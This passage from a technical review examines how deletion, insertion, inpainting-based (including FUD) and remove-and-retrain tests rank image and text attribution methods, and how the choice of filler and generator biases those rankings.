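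For the transformer, the insertion rankings were only slightly more stable than the deletion rankings, but for ResNet50 they were much more stable. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. To measure how unfamiliar each partly filled image was to the network, they computed the distance between its internal features and those of the nearest training image. On average, about 80 percent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, though the exact share depends on the distance cutoff. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

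The difference arises from which images contribute most to each score. A good deletion curve falls early, so most of its area comes from the first few steps, when the photograph is nearly intact. Insertion starts from an image that is all filler, which is unfamiliar to the model. According to Picard and colleagues, the methods that do well on insertion are those that make the image familiar again in the fewest steps, and these tend to be the same methods whatever the filler. Rankings could also stay steady because some methods really are better under every filler, but if most of the score comes from unfamiliar images, steadiness alone is a poor reason to trust the rankings.

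Researchers can also influence which method ranks first by choosing the replacement value. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Wickstrøm and colleagues compared the gradient method, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which passes the output score backward through the network layer by layer. The scores below are deletion areas, so lower is better.

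| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The gradient method ranks first when the replacement value is noise, and LRP ranks first when it is blur. Both replacements are common in published work. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of replacement value, step size and scaling for settings that favored a chosen method. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, the gradient method ranked first in every case, though sometimes by very little.

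One suggestion is to rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a replacement value that favors a particular method, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. The average also weights results from bad replacement values the same as results from good ones.

### Combining two deletion orders

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that depends less on the filler. They start from R, the area under the deletion curve when patches are removed in random order. The faster a filler disrupts the prediction, the smaller R is. Removing the most relevant patches first can lower the area by at most R, and removing the least relevant first can raise it by at most 1 − R, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If R is 0.2, the first test has much less room than the second to separate good attributions from bad ones.

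Their solution is to use both orders:

symmetric relevance gain = area with least relevant first − area with most relevant first

The highest possible score is then R + (1 − R) = 1 for every filler. In the earlier sheep example, the head-first ranking scores 0.625 − 0.325 = 0.300 and the fleece-first ranking scores 0.663 − 0.375 = 0.288. Deletion and insertion disagree about which ranking is better, and the head-first ranking has the higher combined score.

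Across the 40 combinations of filler, patch count and model, this score produced only 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate tests. The remaining disagreements were between neighboring or low-ranked methods. But Picard and colleagues found the same score as unstable as deletion and insertion when they tried it with 12 attribution methods and 10 fillers. They suspect the results differ because Blücher and colleagues did not include fillers that remove a lot of information. Blücher and colleagues also ranked only five methods and a random order, which leaves less room for disagreement and may have contributed to the difference.

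The linear example shows that combining the orders cannot fully remove the dependence on the replacement value. With zeros, ranking x₂ first gives a symmetric gain of 3.75 − 3.25 = 0.5, and ranking x₁ first gives −0.5. With averages, ranking x₁ first gives 1 and ranking x₂ first gives −1. The combined score corrects for how harsh a filler is, but the comparison still differs from one filler to another.

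### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues argue that a good filler should remove information and keep the image close to the training data. They measure closeness by the distance to the nearest training image, and removal by how far the model's raw class scores fall as the filler covers more of the image. None of the standard fillers did well on both measures. Those that lowered the scores most also took the images furthest from the training data.

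Unfamiliar inputs can also lower the raw scores, so some of the trade-off may come from how removal was measured.

A simpler check is to give the model an image made entirely of filler. If the filler held no information, the model should score all classes about equally. Picard and colleagues tested eight fillers this way. ResNet50 confidently predicted particular classes for most of them, so an image that looks blank to a person can evidently still contain evidence for the model.

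Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the model and not on the photograph, because a replacement generated from the rest of the picture can put back what the tester removed, such as the snow behind a husky. They therefore construct one replacement image for each model. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of internal features plus a constant, so they search for an image that makes all of these features zero, leaving only the constants. To keep the image fairly natural, they hold the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases, which control where patterns appear in the image.

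The resulting images look very different from one model to another. In tests, this filler removed information more efficiently than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. It also has several limits:

- The search may stop before it reaches zero, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- Even at zero, the constants in the last layer may favor some classes.
- The search makes the complete image neutral, but a deletion test pastes fragments of it into a photograph, and the model may respond to those differently.

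A better balance between the two measures also does not show that the filler ranks attribution methods correctly. Showing this requires a case where the correct ranking is known.

### When the method and the test share a filler

An attribution method that uses the same filler as the test has an advantage. On a linear model, occlusion with filler r scores feature i as wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and so does integrated gradients if it starts from r. This is the drop in output that a tester measures after replacing the feature with rᵢ. Both methods therefore get the best possible deletion score for any filler they share with the test.

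The choice of replacement also changes the ranking of methods on text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) compared three attribution methods on sentences from film reviews, using tests that deleted words, replaced them or substituted padding. Any of the three methods could come first, depending on the modification. The closer the modification was to a method's own procedure, the better that method scored.

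Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage on images. They used each of four fillers to compute Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a patch over many combinations of the other patches. They then tested each set of values with all four fillers. The table shows how much symmetric relevance gain is lost when the Shapley values are computed with a different filler from the test's.

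| Filler in the Shapley values | Test with average color | Test with pieces of other photographs | Test with a color from the same image | Test with fill from surrounding pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average color | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Pieces of other photographs | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| A color from the same image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Fill from surrounding pixels | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

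Shapley values computed with the same filler as the test came first in three of the four tests and practically tied for first in the other. When the test filled removed areas from surrounding pixels, the matched Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatch scored 0.40, still above the 0.35 scored by LRP, the best of the methods that do not remove features. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the choice of filler does not dominate the results.

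The advantage is still large enough to change a close ranking. In a test that used a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) as the filler and removed only the most relevant patches first, Shapley values based on the average color scored 0.20 above the random order, slightly behind LRP at 0.21. A mismatch of this size cannot explain the poor score of gradient times input, which reached only 0.05 in the main comparison.

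There is also a case for using the same filler in the attribution method and the test. In the linear example, a score of 4 for x₂ means that x₂ adds 4 compared with zero. A test that fills in averages would penalize this score for using a different reference value. Hase and colleagues argue that a feature can be important only relative to some altered input in which it is missing. In their text experiments, they made LIME hide words in the way they recommend for tests and started integrated gradients from a sequence of mask tokens.

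*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) also treats the reference input as part of what is being tested. In regression, where the model predicts a number, both the starting point and the end point can be real cases from the data. The paper gives a condition under which ranking features by their Shapley values gets the best score, and an example in which it does not. Using the same reference for the attribution method and the test therefore does not guarantee the best score when the model is nonlinear.

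The right replacement value depends on the purpose of the test. To check whether an attribution correctly reports the effect of replacing features with a given value, a tester should use that value. When comparing occlusion with the gradient method, testing with the same value that occlusion uses favors occlusion, so the tester should also use values that neither method relies on.

### An attribution that optimizes the test

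*Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) introduces an extreme case of this overlap, a method called TRACE that searches directly for the order of patches with the best deletion score. Deletion depends only on the order of the features, so TRACE does not need to compute importance scores. Finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and TRACE uses simulated annealing instead. It repeatedly swaps two patches and keeps every swap that improves the score, but sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck. With only 16 patches, Wang and Wang could calculate a limit that no order can beat, and TRACE came very close to it.

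They then divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and compared TRACE with eight existing attribution methods. The score was again the difference between the two deletion orders, summed over the steps. On a ResNet-18 model, TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8 with black, average-color and blurred fillers. The best existing method, Grad-CAM, scored between 16.2 and 17.4.

TRACE achieves the best deletion score of any available attribution method, and Wang and Wang recommend it as an explanation. But they also found signs that a high score can come from damaging the image, so the score may not measure faithfulness. When TRACE was optimized only for the fastest fall in confidence, its heatmaps became noisier as the patches got smaller. With 16 large patches, the top-ranked ones were meaningful parts of the picture. Wang and Wang attribute the noise to unfamiliar inputs, since removing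 certain small patches can disrupt the model without removing much evidence. They point out that any test has an explanation that scores best on it, and question whether that is the desired explanation.

TRACE also helps explain why studies of fillers reach different conclusions. Most compare fillers by how they rank existing attribution methods, so their conclusions depend on which methods they include. When Wang and Wang removed single pixels, the choice of filler greatly affected the scores of the gradient method and integrated gradients, but had much less effect on those of Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are smooth. They also removed random patches ranging from one pixel to 32 by 32 pixels. Small patches lowered confidence more than large ones for the same total area removed, and the gap between black and blur fillers shrank as the patches grew.

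With 32-by-32 patches, the same existing method ranked first with all three fillers for five of the six networks. The exception was AlexNet, an older network. Larger patches therefore seem to reduce the problem, but they make the explanation coarser. The test is limited, however, because the three fillers are similar and could give the same result by causing the same errors in the model.

### Removing words

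Testers of language models have more ways to remove a feature. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- **Attention mask:** the model's other words cannot draw on the removed word.
- **Mask token:** a special token takes the word's place.
- **Slicing out:** the word disappears and the text gets shorter.
- **Zero vector:** zeros replace the word's numerical representation.
- **Marginalizing:** a language model proposes words for the gap, and the tester averages the classifier's predictions over the proposals, weighted by their probability.

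They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on film-review sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with ten random seeds each. They then removed the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words with each of the five procedures and compared the models' accuracy.

Of the five procedures, the attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best procedure by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa on the sentence-pair task, and by up to 2.42 and 4.72 points on the sentiment task. Marginalizing was often more than 10 points worse than the best procedure, even though it is the only one that fills the gaps with real words.

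In theory, marginalizing should have done best. If the proposed words and the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the average would be the best possible prediction from the remaining words. The poor result must therefore come from errors in the proposals, the classifier or the averaging. A likely problem is that the proposed words add evidence of their own. If "superb" is missing from "The acting was superb", a language model may well propose "terrible", which the classifier will treat as real evidence of a bad review.

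Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is to the model, because a fluent sentence with the wrong adjective can lower accuracy without being unfamiliar. Comparing replacement values by accuracy is more convincing for the mask token and the zero vector, since neither adds words that could point to the wrong answer. The comparison supports using the attention mask or the mask token with an ordinary model, but it does not show that either gives the correct ranking of attribution methods.

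## Replacing removed regions with plausible content

A tester can use a generative model to fill a removed region with content that fits the rest of the picture, a method called inpainting, instead of painting the region black. The generative model has learned from many photographs which things usually appear next to each other. If it fills the gap well, the classifier receives an ordinary-looking photograph, and unfamiliarity should no longer explain a drop in confidence.

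An inpainting test runs much like a deletion test. At each step, the tester starts again from the original image and masks a larger set of the top-ranked patches. The generator fills in the masked patches based on what is still visible, and the classifier scores the completed image.

### What an inpainting test estimates

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the quantity that this procedure approximates:

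output given the visible part = E[f(visible part, fill)], with the fill drawn from p(hidden part | visible part).

This is the model's average output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, and a single fill gives only one of the outputs in that average.

Suppose a mask hides a sheep, and 70 percent of photographs with the same hills and fence have a sheep in that spot. Suppose also that the model gives "sheep" a probability of 0.90 when there is one and 0.10 when there isn't. The expected output is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66. The drop from 0.90 is only 0.24, even though every pixel of the sheep is gone.

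The fill restores whatever the visible part of the picture implies about the hidden part, so the expected output still reflects that evidence. A small drop may mean that the model did not use the region, or that the region's content could be predicted from the rest of the picture.

The two-feature example shows how large the difference can be. Model A computes x₁, model B computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the two features are always equal in the data. If we remove x₁ from the input (1, 1), the only plausible fill is 1, because x₂ is 1. Both models still output 1, and the same happens if we remove x₂ instead. By this test, neither feature matters on its own to either model, although A uses only x₁. The output changes only when we remove both features. The fill is then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and if these are equally common, the average output is 0.

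Unlike setting features to zero, inpainting gives the same result for every model that fits the data, because it never runs the models on inputs where they disagree. This is an improvement in one respect, and it may suit someone who wants to know what the model learned from the data, but it doesn't show which feature model A uses.

When the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the test can give a wrong answer. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The expected value of x₁ given x₂ is then 0.9x₂. For the input (0.8, 1), model A outputs 0.8.

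| Removal order | Intact | One feature removed | Both removed | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.65 |
| x₂ first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |

A smaller area counts as a better score, so the ranking that puts the unused feature first is rated higher. The fills here come from the exact distribution of the data, so a poor generator is not the cause.

### The first generative fills

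Chang and colleagues used inpainting mainly to compute attributions. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small region of a photograph that preserves the class score when a generator fills in the rest. They also ran an early inpainting version of the deletion test on 1,533 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet had classified correctly. They counted how many pixels they had to replace to lower the class score by a given percentage. FIDO needed the fewest pixels when it used the same generator as the test.

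Chang and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a generator may have helped. They point out that FIDO also beat the versions with blur, noise or average color when it used two other fills, one from a different generator and one that averaged the surrounding pixels. This only partly answers the objection, because both fills also use the visible surroundings, as the test does.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainting model to three existing attribution methods, including occlusion and LIME. Their examples are some of the clearest evidence of how gray fillers affect a classifier. In a photograph of a freight car, graying out much of the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there. LIME generated 100,000 partly grayed images, and the classifier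 labeled about a fifth of them as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a kind of mushroom. When the removed regions were inpainted instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

They also slid a patch across 1,000 photographs and measured its effect at positions outside the box around the main object. A gray patch there changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted patch changed it by 0.04. The gap suggests that more than half of the gray patch's effect came from the filler, though the true effect of hiding the background is unknown because the classifier may use some of it.

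The inpainted versions of occlusion and LIME also did better on ordinary deletion, which sets pixels to zero. On ImageNet, LIME's area under the deletion curve fell from 0.136 to 0.117 (lower is better). The inpainted versions improved without the advantage a method usually gets when the test fills removed regions the same way it does.

### How plausible fills can mislead

An inpainting model can restore the evidence that the tester removed. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of a freight car with a gray patch, the predicted probability fell to 0.391. When an inpainting model filled the same region, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels, filled them in, and preferred fills that restored the original prediction. That criterion makes sense for judging whether an image looks natural to a classifier, but in a masking test the removed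 evidence has to stay out.

The fill can also add evidence for the class or restore evidence that the mask removed. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies partly by the dog and partly by the snow around it. If a tester masks the dog, the most plausible fill is more snow. The added snow is evidence for "husky", so the dog looks less important than it is. If the tester masks some of the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, and the snow looks unimportant too. An attribution that correctly scores both highly would do badly on this test.

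Agarwal and Nguyen saw a cruder version of this when they kept a bird and used the inpainting model to replace the background, which it filled with feathers and beaks. Removing the bird and keeping the background worked much better, because that is closer to what the model had learned to do. In 1,000 photographs with the bird inpainted away, a classifier still identified the species correctly 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent when the bird was replaced with gray and 26.4 percent when it was blurred. Replacing the bird with random noise lowered the rate to 4.4 percent, so the recognition rate alone does not show which filler is best.

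Some classifiers use any generated content as evidence. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rules out inpainting tests for detectors of AI-generated images, because a diffusion model would add the traces the detector relies on.

Even a convincing fill can contain small errors that take the image outside the training distribution. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) trained a network to find regions that diffusion models had repainted. A simple classifier using the network's features reached 88 percent accuracy, and the method also worked on 22 generators that were not used in training. According to *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), inpainting with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, also changes the image outside the mask. These studies show that a network can learn to use such traces, but not whether an ordinary classifier reacts to them. A tester would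 have to check that for the particular classifier being explained.

Finally, the score depends on what the generator has learned. The formula requires fills from the true distribution, but the tester has only the generator's approximation. If the generator paints snow under dogs more often than it appears in photographs, the test understates how much the dog matters. Chang and colleagues accept that generator quality limits their method, and expect the limit to ease as generators improve. Better generators would make fewer visible errors and have fewer biases, but they would still restore evidence, since even an ideal generator restores whatever the visible part implies. Picard and colleagues likewise found that an inpainting filler did not resolve the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar.

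Medical images allow a more direct solution, because healthy tissue is a natural substitute for diseased tissue. *IBO* (2024) paints over cancerous regions with a diffusion model trained only on tissue samples without cancer, so the model is unlikely to paint cancer back in. This approach requires a class that clearly represents the absence of the evidence, and ImageNet has no such class for "sheep".

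### FUD: steering the fill away from the predicted class

For ordinary photographs, Zhu and colleagues try to keep the fill from supporting the original class. Their test, FUD ("Faithfulness Under the Distribution"), appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to remove noise from images and can estimate ∇ log P(x), the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable. FUD fills an image as follows.

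1. Keep the visible pixels and replace the masked ones with random noise.
2. Move the image a small step toward higher probability and add a little fresh noise: x(new) = x + c ∇ log P(x) + √(2c) ε, where c is the step size and ε is random noise.
3. Copy the original visible pixels back into place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the masked region has turned into a plausible picture.
5. Near the end, also push the image away from the predicted class y, by using ∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x) as the direction in step 2.

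Step 3, the hard mask, keeps the pixels under evaluation exactly as they were. Zhu and colleagues also tried a soft mask, which lets the visible pixels vary slightly, and got less faithful copies of the original image.

The class term in step 5 is meant to keep the fill from adding evidence for y. The gradient of log P(y | x) gives the direction in which to change the image to make a classifier more confident in y, so subtracting it pushes the fill toward lower confidence. In the husky example, this would favor bare ground over snow wherever both fit the picture.

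FUD switches the class term on only for the last 5 percent of the steps, the final 50 of 1,000. Before that, the masked region is mostly noise. The classifier never trained on such images, and its gradients could push the fill further from the training data. A classifier with useful gradients on noisy images would need special training, and would no longer be the model under test. (The paper's pseudocode has this switch the wrong way round, with the class term active at the start.)

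The class term also changes what the test estimates. Suppose half of the plausible fills give the predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, so the expected output given the visible part is 0.5. Subtracting ∇ log P(y | x) amounts to weighting each fill by 1/P(y | x). If the term acted at this strength throughout, the 0.1 fills would count nine times as much as the 0.9 fills, and the average would fall to 0.18. FUD applies the term only at the end, so the real shift will differ, but the result is no longer the expected output given the visible part, because it is skewed toward plausible fills that give the predicted class a low probability.

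When the visible part allows only one plausible fill, the term cannot change which fill is used. In the two-feature example, the fill for x₁ would still be 1.

To compare attribution methods, FUD removes the lowest-ranked features first, so a higher score is better. Zhu and colleagues do not remove the highest-ranked features first. They argue that an image with only unimportant features left, such as some grass behind a cat, provides little information. They also argue that the class term would then amplify adversarial effects, which are changes that sway the classifier without removing real evidence.

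### Do FUD's numbers show that it is faithful?

Zhu and colleagues tested FUD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with eleven attribution methods and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Measure | Deletion and insertion | FUD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector AUROC, ResNet-50 | 0.897 | 0.686 |
| Detector AUROC, vision transformer | 0.878 | 0.645 |
| Kendall's tau for integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
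| Kendall's tau for integrated gradients, vision transformer | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Structural similarity to the original image | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The AUROC is the probability that a detector of out-of-distribution inputs rates a random filled image as more unusual than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FUD's images are much harder to detect than those of ordinary deletion and insertion, but their AUROC of 0.686 is still above 0.5, so they are not fully in-distribution.

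Most of this improvement is available without a generator. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills each missing pixel from its neighbors and adds some noise. In Zhu and colleagues' own comparison, this simpler method had an AUROC of 0.712 on ResNet-50. FUD's lead was larger on the vision transformer, where it scored 0.758 and the simpler method scored 0.645.

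The choice of detector also matters. Zhu and colleagues used an energy-based detector, which treats an image as unusual when the classifier's raw class scores are low. Picard and colleagues took falling raw scores as a sign that information was gone. This detector could therefore score an image as unusual when the filler removed all the evidence, and would score it as normal when the filler put the evidence back. The AUROC can't distinguish a realistic fill from one that restores what the tester removed.

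Kendall's tau measures how steadily confidence falls along the deletion curve. It compares every pair of points on the curve and equals 1 if confidence is always lower at the later point. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.22 means that confidence is lower at the later point in 61 percent of pairs, and a tau of 0.69 means that it is lower in about 85 percent. All eleven methods had smoother curves with FUD on both classifiers.

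A correct test need not give smooth curves, so smoothness is not good evidence that a test is correct. Removing features that count against the predicted class, for example, should raise the confidence. A wrong ranking can also give a smooth curve if the evidence is spread over many patches and disappears gradually in any order. The comparison does not show how smooth a curve FUD would give for a random ranking, because none of the eleven methods is one.

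The similarity scores are more worrying because they measure how closely the fill resembles what the tester took out. The hard mask leaves the visible pixels untouched, so every difference from the original lies in the region that FUD repainted. A generator that restored the missing pixels perfectly would get the highest possible score and remove nothing. With half of the pixels masked according to integrated gradients, the similarity was 0.948 on a scale where 1 means identical. Zhu and colleagues count it as a strength that images that keep at least half of the features are "almost indistinguishable from the originals". But if the images are that close, the fill has probably restored much of the removed evidence.

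This could also favor some attribution methods over others. The maps from integrated gradients are often speckled, so each masked pixel has visible neighbors that indicate its color. A generator can restore these scattered pixels far more easily than one large hole. Since FUD rewards methods whose images keep the model confident, easier restoration would raise the scores of methods with speckled maps. The four methods with the highest FUD scores were all variants of integrated gradients or close relatives, which fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues instead think the ranking changed because FUD moves down methods that had benefited from artifacts in ordinary tests. For example, the method with the best insertion score ranked next to last under FUD. The scores alone are not enough to confirm either explanation.

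The class term is also somewhat circular. In Zhu and colleagues' derivation, its gradient comes from the model under test, so the fill is partly designed to lower the confidence that the test then measures. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) deliberately uses such gradients to guide inpainting within a chosen region, and almost always changes the classifier's decision while keeping the image close to the original. A drop in confidence under FUD might therefore reflect the fill's influence on the model rather than the loss of evidence.

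FUD's results suggest that the class term accounts for much of the method's effect. Zhu and colleagues tracked how well the model's confidence reflected the share of features that remained. This measure stayed flat while the diffusion model ran without the class term and rose sharply once the term was switched on. They present this as support for switching the term on late. It also suggests that plain inpainting had left the confidence largely insensitive to how much the tester removed, as one would expect if the fills restored the evidence.

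The paper leaves unclear which model supplied the gradients, and how circular the test is depends on this. The description of the experiments names a separate pretrained classifier for steering the fill. If that classifier supplied the gradients, the circularity objection is much weaker, but "no new evidence" then means only no evidence that the separate classifier recognizes, and the model under test may use different cues.

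Zhu and colleagues concede that the fills can look unnatural to people at extreme levels of removal, but they argue that the image only needs to be familiar to the model, and they rely on the detector to show that it is. That is the right standard for testing one particular model, though the argument depends heavily on a detector that still performs better than chance. They respond to the concern that the class term misleads the model by pointing to the late switch and the single removal order. These measures limit the effect but don't show that it is small. They also expect better diffusion models to improve FUD without changes to its design. The remaining drawback is time, since an evaluation with 100 diffusion steps took about four seconds per image.

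### Repainting the image as another class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, from Tel Aviv University, uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches that the attribution ranks highest. The prompt is the class that the model ranked second for the original image, so the fill isn't meant to be neutral. If the model's top prediction is "sheep" and its second is "goat", the patches are repainted with the prompt "goat", and the attribution passes if the top prediction becomes "goat". Any other change, such as a switch to "jigsaw puzzle", counts as a failure. This filters out many of the strange predictions that black or blurred patches cause.

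The test repaints 10 to 50 percent of the image. Above 50 percent, the generator often changes the image to the second class by adding another object. The test repaints patches of 16 by 16 pixels because Stable Diffusion fills isolated pixels poorly.

When the prediction changes as intended, the test uses a weight to check whether the repainted patches caused the change. The tester runs the attribution method again on the repainted image for the class "goat". The weight is the share of the new top-ranked patches that lie in the repainted area or that the method had already ranked highly for "goat" in the original image. So the test calculates part of the method's score from the method's own rankings. A useless method that always highlighted the center of the image would get the full weight of 1 whenever the prediction changed, because its new map would match the repainted area exactly.

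On three convolutional networks, the metric separated real attribution methods from random maps better than deletion, blur or average color did. For VGG, the separation was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the best alternative. On the vision transformer, the metric did about as well as blur. Separation from random maps is a minimum requirement and does not show that the metric ranks the real methods correctly.

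The new metric also ranks methods differently from the older tests, which put SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks. The new metric put Grad-CAM or a related method, FullGrad, first. The paper suggests that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from unfamiliar images. Another possible reason is that a generator can paint a goat much more easily in one connected region than across scattered patches. If so, the metric rewards maps that leave room for a new object, whether or not the model relied on those regions to classify the image as "sheep".

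The method also works only on images whose second-ranked class the generator can depict. For each ImageNet class, the researchers generated 20 images and kept the class if the model classified at least half of them correctly. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for ResNet and VGG, and 704 for the vision transformer.

In a user study, 22 participants compared the attribution maps ranked highest by the new metric with those ranked highest by the older tests. They overwhelmingly preferred the maps ranked highest by the new metric. The paper treats this as evidence for both faithfulness and plausibility, but the participants chose the map that best matched the picture and the predicted class. They could not see how the model worked, so their votes measure only plausibility.

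*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) extends a similar idea to text. A generator rewrites the words that an attribution ranks highly, to try to change a language model's output while keeping the text fluent. The same caution applies, because each replacement adds new evidence as well as removing the old word.

### Checking the generator's share of the effect

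A tester can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from inpainting itself by inpainting regions that should not matter. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020) applied this to medical scans. Inpainting the diseased regions of mammograms lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.86. Inpainting healthy tissue lowered a tuberculosis classifier's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.88. The second drop is smaller, but the difference is only 0.02 and the classifiers are different, so this is weak evidence that the mammogram result reflects the loss of diseased tissue rather than inpainting itself.

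*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* uses stricter controls to test six models that flag unusual events in surveillance video. A diffusion model regenerates the numerical features of a video from a description of who is in it, what they do and what happens as a result. The tester then deletes part of the description and measures how much the anomaly score changes. One control regenerates the features from the complete description, so that changes caused by regeneration alone are not attributed to the deletion. The other deletes the same number of items at random.

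Deleting the chains of events that led to an outcome changed the scores of all six models far more than random deletions did. The random deletions altered the features about as much, so the size of the alteration can't explain the difference.

The paper also reports training the generator to make the deletions produce different results. The change in score then tracked how far the features had moved rather than what the tester had deleted. A generator trained this way can create the difference that the test is supposed to measure, so the final version is trained only to reconstruct the video. FUD's class term carries a similar risk because it also shapes the fill to affect the result. The video test only partly avoids the problem, because the network that encodes the description is still trained to separate relevant deletions from irrelevant ones. Without that training, targeted and random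 deletions had indistinguishable effects.

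## Retraining the model on masked data

Instead of inpainting masked images to suit the existing model, a tester can train a new model on masked images. Because the new model's training images contain gray holes, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Hooker and colleagues based their remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, on this idea.

### The ROAR procedure

To evaluate an attribution method with ROAR, a tester does the following.

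1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to score the pixels of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10 percent of pixels with the dataset's average color.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the masked training images, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are five trained classifiers, and average their accuracies.
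6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels.

The less accurate a model is after retraining on images without their top-ranked pixels, the better the attribution. Hooker and colleagues used this test to evaluate 18 estimators of pixel importance on three image datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They also made versions of each dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels. In total, they made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 networks.

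The baselines include a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges. Neither depends on the model, so a useful attribution method should beat both. The table gives accuracy in percent after the top-ranked 90 percent of pixels are removed.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
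| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods did no better than random. These were the gradient method, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that blocks negative signals. SmoothGrad did even worse. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two points.

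SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets, although they differ from SmoothGrad only in how they combine the gradients g from 15 noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad = average of g

SmoothGrad-Squared = average of g²

VarGrad = average of g² − (average of g)²

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are nearly equal when the gradients across an image's noisy copies average close to zero, as they seem to on many images. Squaring without the noisy copies brought the basic methods only slightly above random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, but they noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image.

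### The retrained model is a different model

An attribution describes the original model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, which can learn to use features that the original did not use. Gevaert and colleagues therefore argue that ROAR tests how well a method finds informative features in the data, and they left it out of their benchmark of model-centric attributions.

For Model A from the earlier example, ROAR gives the correct ranking and its reverse the same score. Model A computes x₁, so a correct attribution ranks x₁ first, but x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. If we replace x₁ with its average, zero, the training points become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with targets 1 and −1. A retrained model learns to use x₂ and makes no errors. If we mask x₂ instead, the retrained model uses x₁ and again makes no errors.

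Retraining the model on masked data can give a wrong attribution a better score than a correct one. Suppose that feature x₂ always matches the label and feature x₁ matches it 95 percent of the time, but the model we want to explain uses only x₁. If we mask x₁ and retrain, the new model uses x₂ and reaches 100 percent accuracy. If we mask x₂ instead, it reaches only 95 percent. Lower accuracy counts as a better score, so an attribution that ranks x₂ first scores better than one that ranks x₁ first, although the original model doesn't use x₂.

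Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models differ, and answer it by considering what can happen to accuracy after retraining:

- **Accuracy falls.** The removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original model, so the attribution deserves its good score.
- **Accuracy holds because the original model had no use for the pixels.** The attribution deserves its bad score. This includes information that the model could not use, such as a nonlinear pattern in a linear model, since a retrained model of the same type cannot use it either.
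- **Accuracy holds because other pixels carry the same information.** The tester can detect this by removing more pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

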